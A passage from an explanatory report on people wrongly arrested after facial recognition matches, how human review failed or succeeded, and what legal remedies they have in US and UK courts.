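In the second row the witness's choice adds very little, although to a judge reading a warrant application it may sound just as convincing.

Better fillers would help, but a lineup built around a mistaken match would still leave the witness with no real perpetrator to choose, as a New Jersey appeals court warned in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). The ACLU, which represented Williams, naturally stresses this danger, but Detroit's police chief also acknowledged in 2023 that going straight from a face match to a lineup could taint the lineup. Besides restricting arrest warrants, Detroit now requires that, before any lineup, a supervisor confirm that reliable evidence other than the face match points to the suspect.

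### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer can also catch an error and still fail to stop its consequences. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside the school after football practice. The school's cameras used gun-detection software from Omnilert, an American company. The principal's letter to families and Omnilert's statement to BBC News give this sequence:

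1. The software flagged what turned out to be a Doritos bag as a possible gun.
2. Omnilert's review team checked the image and passed the alert to the school district's safety team.
3. The district's safety staff found no gun and cancelled the alert.
4. The principal did not realise that they had cancelled it. She reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police.
5. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him. They found no weapon.

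Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had functioned as intended. The district's superintendent likewise said the software had done its job by prompting people to look. They have a point, since the district's reviewers got the right answer, but their cancellation did not stop the principal from acting on the original alert. County councilman Izzy Patoka called on the school system to review its procedures.

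### What the ICO found in five police forces

British regulators have looked at whether police have organised human review properly. In August 2026 the ICO reported on its audits of five forces in England and Wales. Winson writes in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The recommendations cover good practice as well as legal compliance, so they do not amount to 107 breaches. The forces met expected standards in some areas, but the ICO wanted clearer senior oversight, better training, better records of the images they used, and more checks for accuracy and bias.

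Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* describes the first audit in the series, which covered South Wales and Gwent police in 2025. It examined whether the forces' use of facial recognition was necessary, proportionate, fair and accurate, and complied with data protection law throughout. The ICO praised both forces for using trained staff to oversee the results, so that no decision was fully automated. It also found that they could show where their images came from and that they formally assessed each live deployment beforehand. A South Wales chief superintendent said the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest there and had produced no false alerts for several years.

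Audits like these can show that a trained person reviews each match, but measuring how often the reviewer is right requires cases with known answers. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff see at work. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened. Picking one of these faces would expose an error that might otherwise go unnoticed.

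### When review catches errors

Reviewers need enough time to compare two faces. An examiner may have weeks, while a shop guard may have only moments before a flagged customer walks away. But time does not make up for a lack of skill. In an earlier round of the passport experiment, students had no time limit on each list and still got only 45% of the adult lists right.

Reviewers also need to judge the faces before they learn the software's match score, the candidate's record or a colleague's opinion. Stewart and Kukucka suggest the software should hide these details, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. If the reviewer then changes that decision, the original should stay on file so a defence lawyer can see what changed the reviewer's mind.

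Even a careful, independent reviewer may be unable to tell apart two people who look very similar. The best evidence is then something other than the face, such as phone location data, a work schedule or a receipt.

Finally, a reviewer who finds an error needs the authority to stop any response the alert has started. This is hard to arrange when an alert concerns a gun, because people could die while waiting for a review if the gun is real. A school that alerts several people at once can at least send the cancellation to all of them just as quickly, and to the police if someone has already called them.

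## How do people arrested after a false match clear their names?

In the publicly known American cases, prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, often only after the accused or a lawyer produced evidence that police could have checked before the arrest. Between the face search and the arrest, detectives normally look into the suspect and a judge reads the warrant application, and a witness may also view photographs. Any of them could notice that the software picked the wrong person.

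### The case against Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. This account of the investigation comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in July, so it gives only one side's allegations.

On 2 November 2023 a man in the Jacksonville Beach restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was turned at an angle and partly in shadow. The manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. The man also seemed to have ordered online, which would have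 left payment or account records. The complaint alleges that O'Connell pursued neither the older footage nor the records.

O'Connell sent the images to nearby agencies. James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a face search and replied on 15 December. O'Connell's notes describe the similarity score as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Walters allegedly didn't tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned, what their scores were, or that the result was only an investigative lead.

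That afternoon O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Both details gave O'Connell a way to test the match, but he replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. Dillon then called the police in Fort Myers and Jacksonville Beach, and people at both departments told him O'Connell's call sounded like a hoax or a scam. Dillon heard nothing more for eight months.

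In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was completely sure, though she had been busy working during the incident more than two months earlier. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. A lineup built around a face match can repeat the software's mistake.

Two days later an analyst searched licence-plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. No reader in the county had recorded either one on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was the only check police made on where he had been. It counted in his favour but didn't prove his innocence, because he could have travelled in another car.

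O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July, after six months with no entries in the case record. His application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, it left out facts that might have raised doubts: the plate search, the phone call, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the distance to Dillon's home. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

A Lee County deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. When Dillon and his wife protested, the deputy replied that it wasn't his agency's investigation. Dillon spent the night in jail and posted bond the next day. He pleaded not guilty on 7 October, and prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October. The complaint states that this was 69 days after the arrest, but the dates it gives are 59 days apart. It doesn't explain why prosecutors dropped the charges.

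The damage to Dillon's reputation continued after the dismissal. It took him nearly a year to have the arrest expunged from his record. Lee County removed his mugshot from its website only after a television reporter intervened, and copies stayed up elsewhere.

Jacksonville Beach police responded that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face database that many Florida agencies share, said the officer was wrong to find probable cause (the reasonable grounds US law requires for an arrest) from a search result alone. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who brought him a face match as probable cause.

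Besides the match, O'Connell had the manager's choice from the lineup. Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, officers were to make their own identification and not rely solely on the software. The complaint argues that an officer could think a lineup satisfied this rule. A rule that named acceptable corroboration, such as location records or physical evidence, would be harder to satisfy with a second opinion about the same face.

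Waters's own office faces a similar accusation over Jalil Richardson, whom it had arrested in March 2026 for a car theft in Jacksonville. The ACLU alleges that staff called a search result an "85% match" and then did nothing more than show the victim a photo lineup. Richardson had been at work 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May.

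### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, became a suspect because of a photograph that may not have shown the offender. In the spring of 2025, a woman used a fake ID in bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo used software from Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of pictures from the internet, to search for the face on the card. The search led them to Lipps, and they shared the lead with Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures.

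Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out at a press conference that the photo on a fake ID does not necessarily show the person using it (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). If the card carried a picture of Lipps, the software may have recognised her correctly, and the error was to assume that she was the woman in the bank.

Comparing Lipps with the woman in the surveillance footage might have exposed the error. Her lawsuit alleges that the two had different builds, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). West Fargo police, who had the same lead, decided they had too little evidence to charge anyone in their own fraud case. Fargo police sought a warrant, and a judge signed it on 1 July.

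News reports give different figures for how long Lipps was in jail. The 108 days reported by NewsTalk 98.7 cover only her time in Tennessee, where officers arrested her on 14 July. She entered a North Dakota jail on 30 October, according to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), and left on 24 December, 55 days later. In total, she spent 163 days in jail, a little over five months, which some reports round up to six.

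The false accusation may not account for all of that time. According to ABC News, Lipps's own complaint says Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo police said they could not tell whether the probation matter or a fight over extradition caused the delay. A North Dakota court set a $100,000 bond, which she could not pay.

Bank records placed Lipps in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, but for five months nobody showed them to the police. Her court-appointed lawyer in North Dakota obtained the records, and police learned of them on 12 December. They interviewed her a week later, and the charges were dropped on 23 December.

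Fargo police say they didn't know Lipps was in custody until 5 December. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that her lawyers told CNN they had seen an email notifying North Dakota officers of her arrest on the day it happened. Police Chief Dave Zibolski acknowledged that earlier notice would have let his department resolve the matter sooner, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He proposed a daily check of the jail's booking list.

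Lipps's release did not formally clear her, because the court dismissed the charges without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring them again. In Flag Family Media's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, the chief said other investigative steps had supported the case and that he still did not know whether she was involved. At the press conference a week later, he admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps. He also banned the use of other departments' facial recognition. Her lawyer Dane DeKrey told Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that the authorities had refused or ignored requests to state that she played no part in the frauds. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to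 dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Jason Killinger's identity documents

Lipps's alibi took months to reach the police, but Jason Killinger was carrying identification when security staff stopped him at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023. The casino's cameras had matched him to a man it had banned for falling asleep there, and the software reportedly rated the match as 100 percent certain.

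Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driver's licence that met the federal Real ID standard, and they showed a different name from the banned man's. The police officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant about the conflict, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could settle his identity. Jager said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with somebody at the state's motor vehicle department. He treated the licence as evidence of a more elaborate crime when it should have made him doubt the match.

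Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports Jager's testimony that accepting matches from reputable businesses was the police department's custom. According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager also took full responsibility and agreed that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration. He has since had training and says he would act differently. The casino settled with Killinger, and a judge allowed him to add the city to his suit.

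Of these four people, the two who had to be brought from another state spent by far the longest in jail.

| Person | Evidence of innocence | Time in custody | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger | Identity documents in another name | Several hours in handcuffs | Treatment for a shoulder condition |
| Robert Dillon | Scar, plate-reader search, distance from the scene | One night | $1,500 for bond, several thousand dollars for a lawyer, about a month's work |
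| Jalil Richardson | At work in another state | Nearly three months | Job, home, custody of two children |
| Angela Lipps | Bank records | 163 days, some of it possibly for the probation matter | Home, car, belongings, dog |

Money matters as well as distance. Dillon got out of jail after one night by borrowing the bond money and pledging the title to his truck. If he hadn't been able to raise it, he could have stayed in jail until the charges were gone, despite having the same evidence in his favour.

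### People without an alibi

Dillon, Richardson and Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes. An innocent person who lives nearby may have been at home alone, with no receipt or time sheet to show where she was. By the time she is arrested, she may not remember what she did that day.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that police arrested Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis in August 2021 for an attack on a train platform eight months earlier. The match came from a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. Gatlin thought he had been at home with his family on the day of the attack, but he wasn't sure and couldn't prove it. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

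One man arrested after a false match had no alibi, so his public defender, Brooke Lima, challenged the identification itself. She first learned that police used face searches when she saw one mentioned in his police report. She studied the technology, consulted an expert and argued that the image was too poor to search. The software's manual called for a high-quality picture.

The decisive evidence was a body-camera video of the photo lineup. The victim, who had a brain injury, told officers he remembered very little and at first pointed to another man. After a detective encouraged him to keep looking and to imagine the men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin. A police report had mentioned the recording, but the prosecutor learned of it only when an officer mentioned it in a deposition, months after the arrest. A judge watched the video in February 2024 and excluded the identification, and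 prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

The lead detective admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify someone. St. Louis County police told the newspaper that they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review cases where a face search contributes to an arrest.

The prosecution had the burden of proof, but Gatlin waited more than two years for a ruling on its evidence. A less persistent lawyer might never have seen the video. Others have depended on their families. Maryland police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022. He told the newspaper he got out because his wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer who had identified him. The officer retracted the identification.

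### Why the known cases are a minimum

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) counts 15 people known to have been arrested in the United States after a false match. Counts differ partly because of what they include. The Washington Post had counted eight by January 2025, among them Jason Vernau, whom Miami police held for three days over a fraudulent cheque. The software had identified Vernau correctly, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a genuine cheque. The ACLU's complaint does not list his arrest among the wrongful arrests it names.

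A larger difficulty is that most searches leave no public record. The newspaper used government contracts, press reports and records requests to identify 75 police departments that use facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which the technology had led to arrests. Seventeen of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. The reporters found that 15 of the remaining 23, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

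That is nearly two-thirds of the 23 departments with usable records, not two-thirds of arrests, and those departments may not be typical of the country. A person arrested without independent evidence may also be the right one. Some departments denied making arrests on matches alone but provided no documents to support this. Others argued that officers can judge whether two photographs show the same man. The prosecutor responsible for Florence, Kentucky, where the reporters found four arrests made without independent evidence, said he trusted officers to use common sense.

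Vague wording in police documents helps to hide these cases. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations from departments in 15 states and found that police had arrested hundreds of people after a face search, many of whom never learned about the search. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified", without explaining how, and the reporters found similarly vague wording in many other files. A defendant who reads such a phrase may assume that a witness named him.

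Plea bargains also hide wrongful arrests. Outsiders could recognise the eight arrests in the newspaper's count as wrongful largely because the charges were dismissed in every case. One of the four people arrested in Florence pleaded guilty to theft and may well have been guilty. But an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain, perhaps to get out of jail, is recorded as a correct match. The count also tends to miss people whose alibis were too weak to convince anyone.

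### What the defence gets to see

Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give defendants evidence that is favourable to them and material to the case. It is less clear what they must disclose about a face search. Police may argue that the search only produced a lead and that the real evidence is the witness who later picked out the suspect. Defence lawyers reply that the witness saw the suspect's photograph only because of the search. The other candidates returned by the search may also include the real offender.

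New York police ran a search that pointed to Francisco Arteaga as a robbery suspect, and witnesses then chose him from photo arrays. His lawyers asked for the image that police had searched and any edits to it, the other candidates, the software's error rates and the analyst's qualifications. In *State v. Arteaga*, the New Jersey appeals court accepted much of the defence's reasoning and sided with them. It reasoned that nobody could tell whether this material would help Arteaga until his lawyers had examined it.

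The original image would show the defence whether the face was clear enough to search, and any edits would show whether an analyst added detail that the camera never recorded. The candidate list would show whether the defendant scored far above everyone else or was one of several people with similar scores. It could also give the defence another suspect to investigate.

Willie Allen Lynch, a Florida defendant, had less success contesting a match. In 2015 a Jacksonville analyst sent detectives his photograph and criminal history, naming him as the likely seller in a $50 drug deal, although the software had rated the match as low confidence. The ACLU writes that Lynch maintained the match was false but was denied the pretrial information he needed to challenge it. The analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded during the appeal that they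 had never received photographs of the other possible matches.

The New Jersey ruling does not bind courts in other states, and The Washington Post found in January 2025 that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring disclosure of police face searches. A 2024 Maryland law requires prosecutors to tell the defence when police used such a search.

Even a strong right to disclosure helps only if the prosecutor knows that a search took place. The prize entry for The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* describes how police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by quietly asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. If the officer then writes only that the suspect "has been identified", the prosecutor doesn't know there was a search to disclose, and the defence lawyer has no reason to ask about it.

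## What can a wrongly arrested person win in court?

When the charges are dropped, a wrongly arrested person does not get back her lost wages, legal costs or job. She usually has to sue to recover them. Most plaintiffs sue under Section 1983, an 1871 federal law that lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Proving her innocence is not enough to win, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids only unreasonable arrests, and courts accept that a reasonable officer will sometimes arrest the wrong person.

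### What the plaintiff has to prove

The main dispute is usually about probable cause, which requires much less evidence than a conviction does. In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio appeals court opinion, Calabrese (2025) quotes an 1813 description of probable cause as circumstances that "warrant suspicion". Courts look at what the officer knew at the time, so a work schedule found after the arrest may prove the plaintiff's innocence without proving that the arrest was unlawful. In a civil suit, the plaintiff normally has to show that probable cause was missing, whereas the prosecution had the burden of proof in the criminal case.

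A wrongly arrested person has a harder case if the police had a warrant. Courts presume that the affidavit, the officer's sworn statement supporting the warrant, is valid, and they defer to the judge who signed the warrant. This deference makes sense if the judge weighed the evidence independently, but the judge usually sees only what the officer chose to include.

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a criminal case whose test courts also use in civil suits. The test has two steps:

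1. The person challenging the warrant shows that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. In Ohio, reckless disregard means that the officer had serious doubts about the statement. Leaving out a fact can count too, if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so.
2. The court corrects the affidavit, removing what was false and adding what was missing, and asks whether it still establishes probable cause. If it does, the challenge fails.

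Careless police work therefore doesn't satisfy the first step, and even a serious lie may not satisfy the second. The test also works best against officers who found contrary evidence and kept it from the judge. A detective who runs only one face search has no contradictory results to leave out. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports that Robert Dillon's lawyers filed a proposed new complaint on 30 November alleging that police had contradictory face search results and never showed them to the judge.

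Qualified immunity protects individual officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. Its defenders argue that officers shouldn't have to pay for failing to predict how courts will answer a new question. Critics reply that courts may never answer it. A court can grant immunity without deciding whether the officer's conduct was lawful, which leaves the next plaintiff with no precedent either. Cushing's *qualified immunity* quotes the appeals judge Don Willett, who compared the doctrine to Catch-22 because plaintiffs must find precedents while courts produce fewer of them.

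The outcome often depends on how closely the earlier case must resemble the new one. Courts sometimes accept a general rule, and hardly anybody could sue over a false match if the earlier case had to involve face recognition. The case note *Sixth Circuit* (2025) describes a May 2025 decision by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, which refused immunity to officers in Grand Rapids. They were looking for an adult white woman with a ponytail and handcuffed an 11-year-old Black girl without one. A plaintiff whom software picked out despite an obvious mismatch could make a similar argument.

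Police officers can also lose qualified immunity over suggestive identifications. *Sixth Circuit Denies Qualified Immunity For Cop Framing Innocent Man* (2025) describes a Detroit man who spent 15 years in jail for a murder he did not commit. An eyewitness had identified him from a single photograph, and the detective failed to disclose that the same witness had picked another man from a photo array. The court let the man's claims against the detective go ahead. A concurring judge agreed that precedent required this result but had doubts about it.

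Cities can't claim qualified immunity, and they can afford larger payments than a detective can. But a city isn't liable just because it employs the officer. The plaintiff has to show that a city policy, an established custom or a deliberate failure to train caused the violation. In Jason Killinger's suit, the arresting officer testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses, which could help Killinger show such a custom. The Washington Post found four arrests in Florence, Kentucky, that were made without independent evidence. Those arrests could help a plaintiff there in the same way, though the plaintiff would still need to show that the city knew of the practice or tolerated it.

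### Why Osorio's case survived and Woodruff's did not

Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque, and he is suing Detective Ryan Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In early November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech, the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

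Kilmer had denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, but Meredith refused him immunity at this stage. The ruling covers both the weakness of the evidence and the way the detective presented it. The judge saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

Osorio has not won yet. A judge deciding an early request to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer may later produce evidence that he did more than Osorio alleges, and he can raise immunity again after both sides have gathered evidence. Officers can also appeal a refusal of immunity before trial if the dispute is about the law. A district judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts, and by itself it does little to show that the law was clearly established.

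Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit got further before it failed. Detroit police arrested her for carjacking and robbery in February 2023, while she was pregnant. She sued the city and Detective LaShauntia Oliver for $25 million, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*. By December 2024, Oliver was the only defendant named on the ACLU's brief in the case. Oliver had already asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge grants when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that could change the result.

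On 5 August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Levy found the arrest and detention troubling but concluded that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the arrest lacked probable cause. Police had put Woodruff's photograph in a lineup after a face search of gas station video, and the carjacking victim picked her. Oliver was not immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

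Levy wrote that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the software and mistakes by its operators. Woodruff still lost because the detective had a victim's identification as well as the match.

Federal courts in Michigan and Kentucky generally accept an eyewitness identification as probable cause unless the officer had an apparent reason to doubt it. The question in Woodruff's case was whether a false match gives an officer that reason. The ACLU argued that reliance on the flawed search had tainted the investigation and that police never had probable cause (*Woodruff v. Oliver*, 2024). The argument is sound as a matter of evidence, because the lineup was not independent of the match. Legally, though, Oliver could cite the victim's choice as a second source, whereas Osorio's complaint alleges that Kilmer had no second source.

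The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Meredith had only allegations, which described a detective who relied on a match alone, while Levy had evidence that a lineup followed the match. If other judges follow both rulings, a detective could avoid liability by showing a witness the person the software picked out.

Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, said that police should have kept investigating and that Woodruff planned to appeal. But once police have probable cause, the Fourth Amendment doesn't generally require them to look for evidence that might clear the suspect.

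### How a lead became an "identification" in *State v. Tolbert*

Criminal defendants can use the same rules to keep evidence out of a trial. Qeyeon Tolbert is charged with murdering Blake Story, who was shot on a Cleveland street on 14 February 2024. Street cameras recorded the shooting. Six days later, detectives watching a live feed saw a man with the gunman's build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area around the same apartment building. The man went to a shop, and the detectives collected its security footage.

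They sent still images to a regional fusion center, an office that shares intelligence between police agencies. A search with Clearview AI's software produced Tolbert as a lead, and detectives learned that he was on parole and registered at Apartment 1 in that building. According to Calabrese, they also compared the shop's images with other pictures of him.

Detective Michael Legg then applied for a warrant to search the apartment. The affidavit stated that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the fusion center, but didn't mention face recognition. In its email, the center had called Tolbert only a "likely match", and its report included a disclaimer that investigators should treat the result as a lead and verify it independently. Police searched the apartment, found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit, and arrested Tolbert.

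In January 2025 the trial judge excluded everything police had found in the search, comparing the undisclosed source to an anonymous informant. Prosecutors said they couldn't get a murder conviction without that evidence (The Record, *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*). The appeals court reversed the decision that September and sent the case back because the trial judge had never decided whether Legg made a deliberate or reckless false statement, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough to justify the search. It didn't rule that the affidavit was honest or that the search was lawful.

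The trial court excluded the evidence a second time, and the state appealed again. Hoodline's *cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) described that appeal as pending in June.

Much of the argument is about the second step of *Franks*. Without the sentence about the identification, the affidavit still describes a man who looked like the gunman going in and out of the building's front door. The state argues that this is enough, because the door leads only to Apartment 1. The ACLU, which filed a brief supporting Tolbert, replies that Legg did not tell the judge where the door led. The affidavit describes a three-storey building with several apartments, and only the face match connected the suspect to one of them.

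The Ohio Supreme Court also held in *State v. Castagnola* (2015) that an officer may draw reasonable conclusions but must not present a significant one to the judge as if it were an observed fact. The ACLU argues that Legg broke this rule by presenting a likely match and some supporting evidence as an identification. Prosecutors deny that the affidavit contained any false statements or improper inferences.

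Tolbert's case is about whether a judge got the chance to assess the match, and these rulings do not establish that the software picked the wrong man. A win would mainly help a defendant against whom police found apparently strong evidence. Excluding the results of a search does not help an innocent person whose home contained nothing incriminating. Still, the threat of losing a murder case may give detectives a better reason to describe matches accurately than the remote prospect of a damages claim.

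Courts can also exclude evidence of the match. In a Minnesota burglary case, *State v. Archambault*, an analyst searched for a man seen carrying a television out of a clinic and reviewed 20 booking photographs. She chose Gerald Archambault as a possible match and did not keep the search results. In September 2024 a judge ruled that the software and the process did not reliably produce accurate results, and barred evidence of the match. But the judge refused to dismiss the charge, because an independent tip had also named Archambault. If the tipster had not heard about the match, the tip provides corroboration that a photo lineup can't.

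### What Reid and Williams obtained by settling

Police arrested Randal Reid in Georgia the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, accusing him of stealing purses in Louisiana. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of a book on digital policing, notes that he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail. Kashmir Hill and Ryan Mac reported in The New York Times that the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to a "credible source" without mentioning face recognition. Reid later settled his lawsuit for $200,000.

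Robert Williams, who was held for about 30 hours, received a $300,000 settlement from Detroit in June 2024. Reid was in jail nearly five times as long and got a third less. Settlements depend on what each side thinks it might win or lose at trial and how much it wants to avoid one, so they are a poor measure of what a day in jail is worth. A settlement also ends the case before a final ruling, so the next person to sue has no new precedent to cite against a claim of immunity.

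Williams did obtain something that a damages award alone would not have given him. He had sued the city, its police chief and the detective, as the ACLU's complaint shows. His lawyers blamed inadequate policies, poor training and suggestive lineups as well as the match itself, according to the ACLU of Michigan. These claims reached beyond the conduct of one detective, and the settlement did too:

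- Detroit police need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a lineup, and may not arrest anyone on a face match and a lineup alone.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department has to audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

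These rules would have barred detectives from going from a face match to a lineup and then to a warrant, as they did with Woodruff. But Levy found that Woodruff had not shown this sequence to be unconstitutional. Williams's agreement therefore protects people better than Levy's ruling does, but only in Detroit and for a limited period.

The audit is the only term that could help people who have never sued, because it may reveal arrests in which officers had no independent evidence. It can help only if the files record what officers did after the search and somebody contacts the people arrested. Michigan Chronicle reports that Detroit police have changed their policy and say they will not arrest people based on matches or lineups alone. Published audit findings would be better evidence of compliance than the department's assurance.

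### Laws that bar arrests on a match alone

Washington, Colorado and Maine have written into law the warning that a face match is only a lead, and require other evidence to establish probable cause. But these laws don't clearly exclude lineups, so a detective can treat a witness's choice as the other evidence.

Maryland's 2024 law is a little stricter, because the additional evidence must be "independently obtained". A defence lawyer can argue that this rules out a lineup based on the match. Detroit's settlement resolves that question by naming lineups explicitly.

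In Virginia, by contrast, police may not include a face match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant can use one to support his innocence. This keeps a high similarity score from swaying a judge. But a judge who reads that a witness confidently chose the suspect may not learn that software selected the suspect first. The central complaint in Tolbert's case is that the software's role was hidden. A better rule might forbid police to rely on the match but require them to disclose it.

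ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

When police break one of these rules, the person arrested isn't automatically entitled to damages. Section 1983 enforces federal rights, and the Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) that an arrest with probable cause can satisfy the Fourth Amendment even if state law forbids it. To win damages, the arrested person needs a remedy in state law or has to show that the officer also violated the Constitution.

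Departmental policies are weaker still. Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023), a model policy for police departments, includes a disclaimer that it does not increase an officer's civil liability. Under the May 2025 revision (Kentucky League of Cities, 2025), a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Osorio's complaint cites the Florence department's policy that matches are only leads. That policy may help show that Kilmer knew the limits of a match, but a breach of it would not win the case.

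One reason for such disclaimers is that departments might write weaker policies if every departure from a careful one led to damages. But the disclaimers also mean that an arrested person can do little to enforce a police chief's promise of human verification.

### Challenging a policy in London

British law offers another route, judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Shaun Thompson used it against the Metropolitan Police after live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched him to a person on a watchlist in February 2024. By his account, officers held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, even though he showed them identity documents.

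Thompson brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the force's policy, which the force defended as lawful, gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. A similar argument had succeeded in 2020, when the Court of Appeal found in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the Welsh force's rules left too much to officers' discretion. Ed Bridges, who had not been falsely matched, won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and the decision led police to rewrite their policies.

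A claim like this can challenge a practice that affects thousands of people, without proof that any one officer behaved badly. It is less useful for compensating someone police stopped by mistake. In England that person can sue for false imprisonment, and the police must then prove that they had lawful grounds for the detention, whereas Woodruff had the burden of proof herself. Even so, a live alert and a quick comparison of faces may be enough to justify a short stop.

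### People whom lawsuits do not reach

An innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail generally can't sue over the arrest. Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), a plaintiff can't win damages on a claim that implies her conviction was wrong until a court or governor has set the conviction aside. People whose charges were dropped are in a better position, because the Supreme Court held in 2022 that someone suing for malicious prosecution has to show only that the case ended without a conviction. The ruling removes one obstacle for plaintiffs like Angela Lipps, who never received a formal statement of innocence.

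Time limits exclude others. Kentucky and Tennessee allow one year for most Section 1983 claims, and that year may start running before the plaintiff learns that software was involved. If the affidavit attributes the match to a "credible source", she could miss the deadline before she has any reason to question the identification. The ACLU points out that Tolbert could challenge his warrant only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search.

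Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, argues that lawyers and scholars have focused too much on the Fourth Amendment and should use the rules of evidence to reduce wrongful arrests, counter secrecy and challenge the belief that machines don't make mistakes. This would help most during a prosecution, when a jailed defendant has more use for the candidate list than for damages years later. It would help less for someone like Dillon, whom police arrested and jailed before he had a lawyer.

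## How does a shopper challenge a facial recognition alert?

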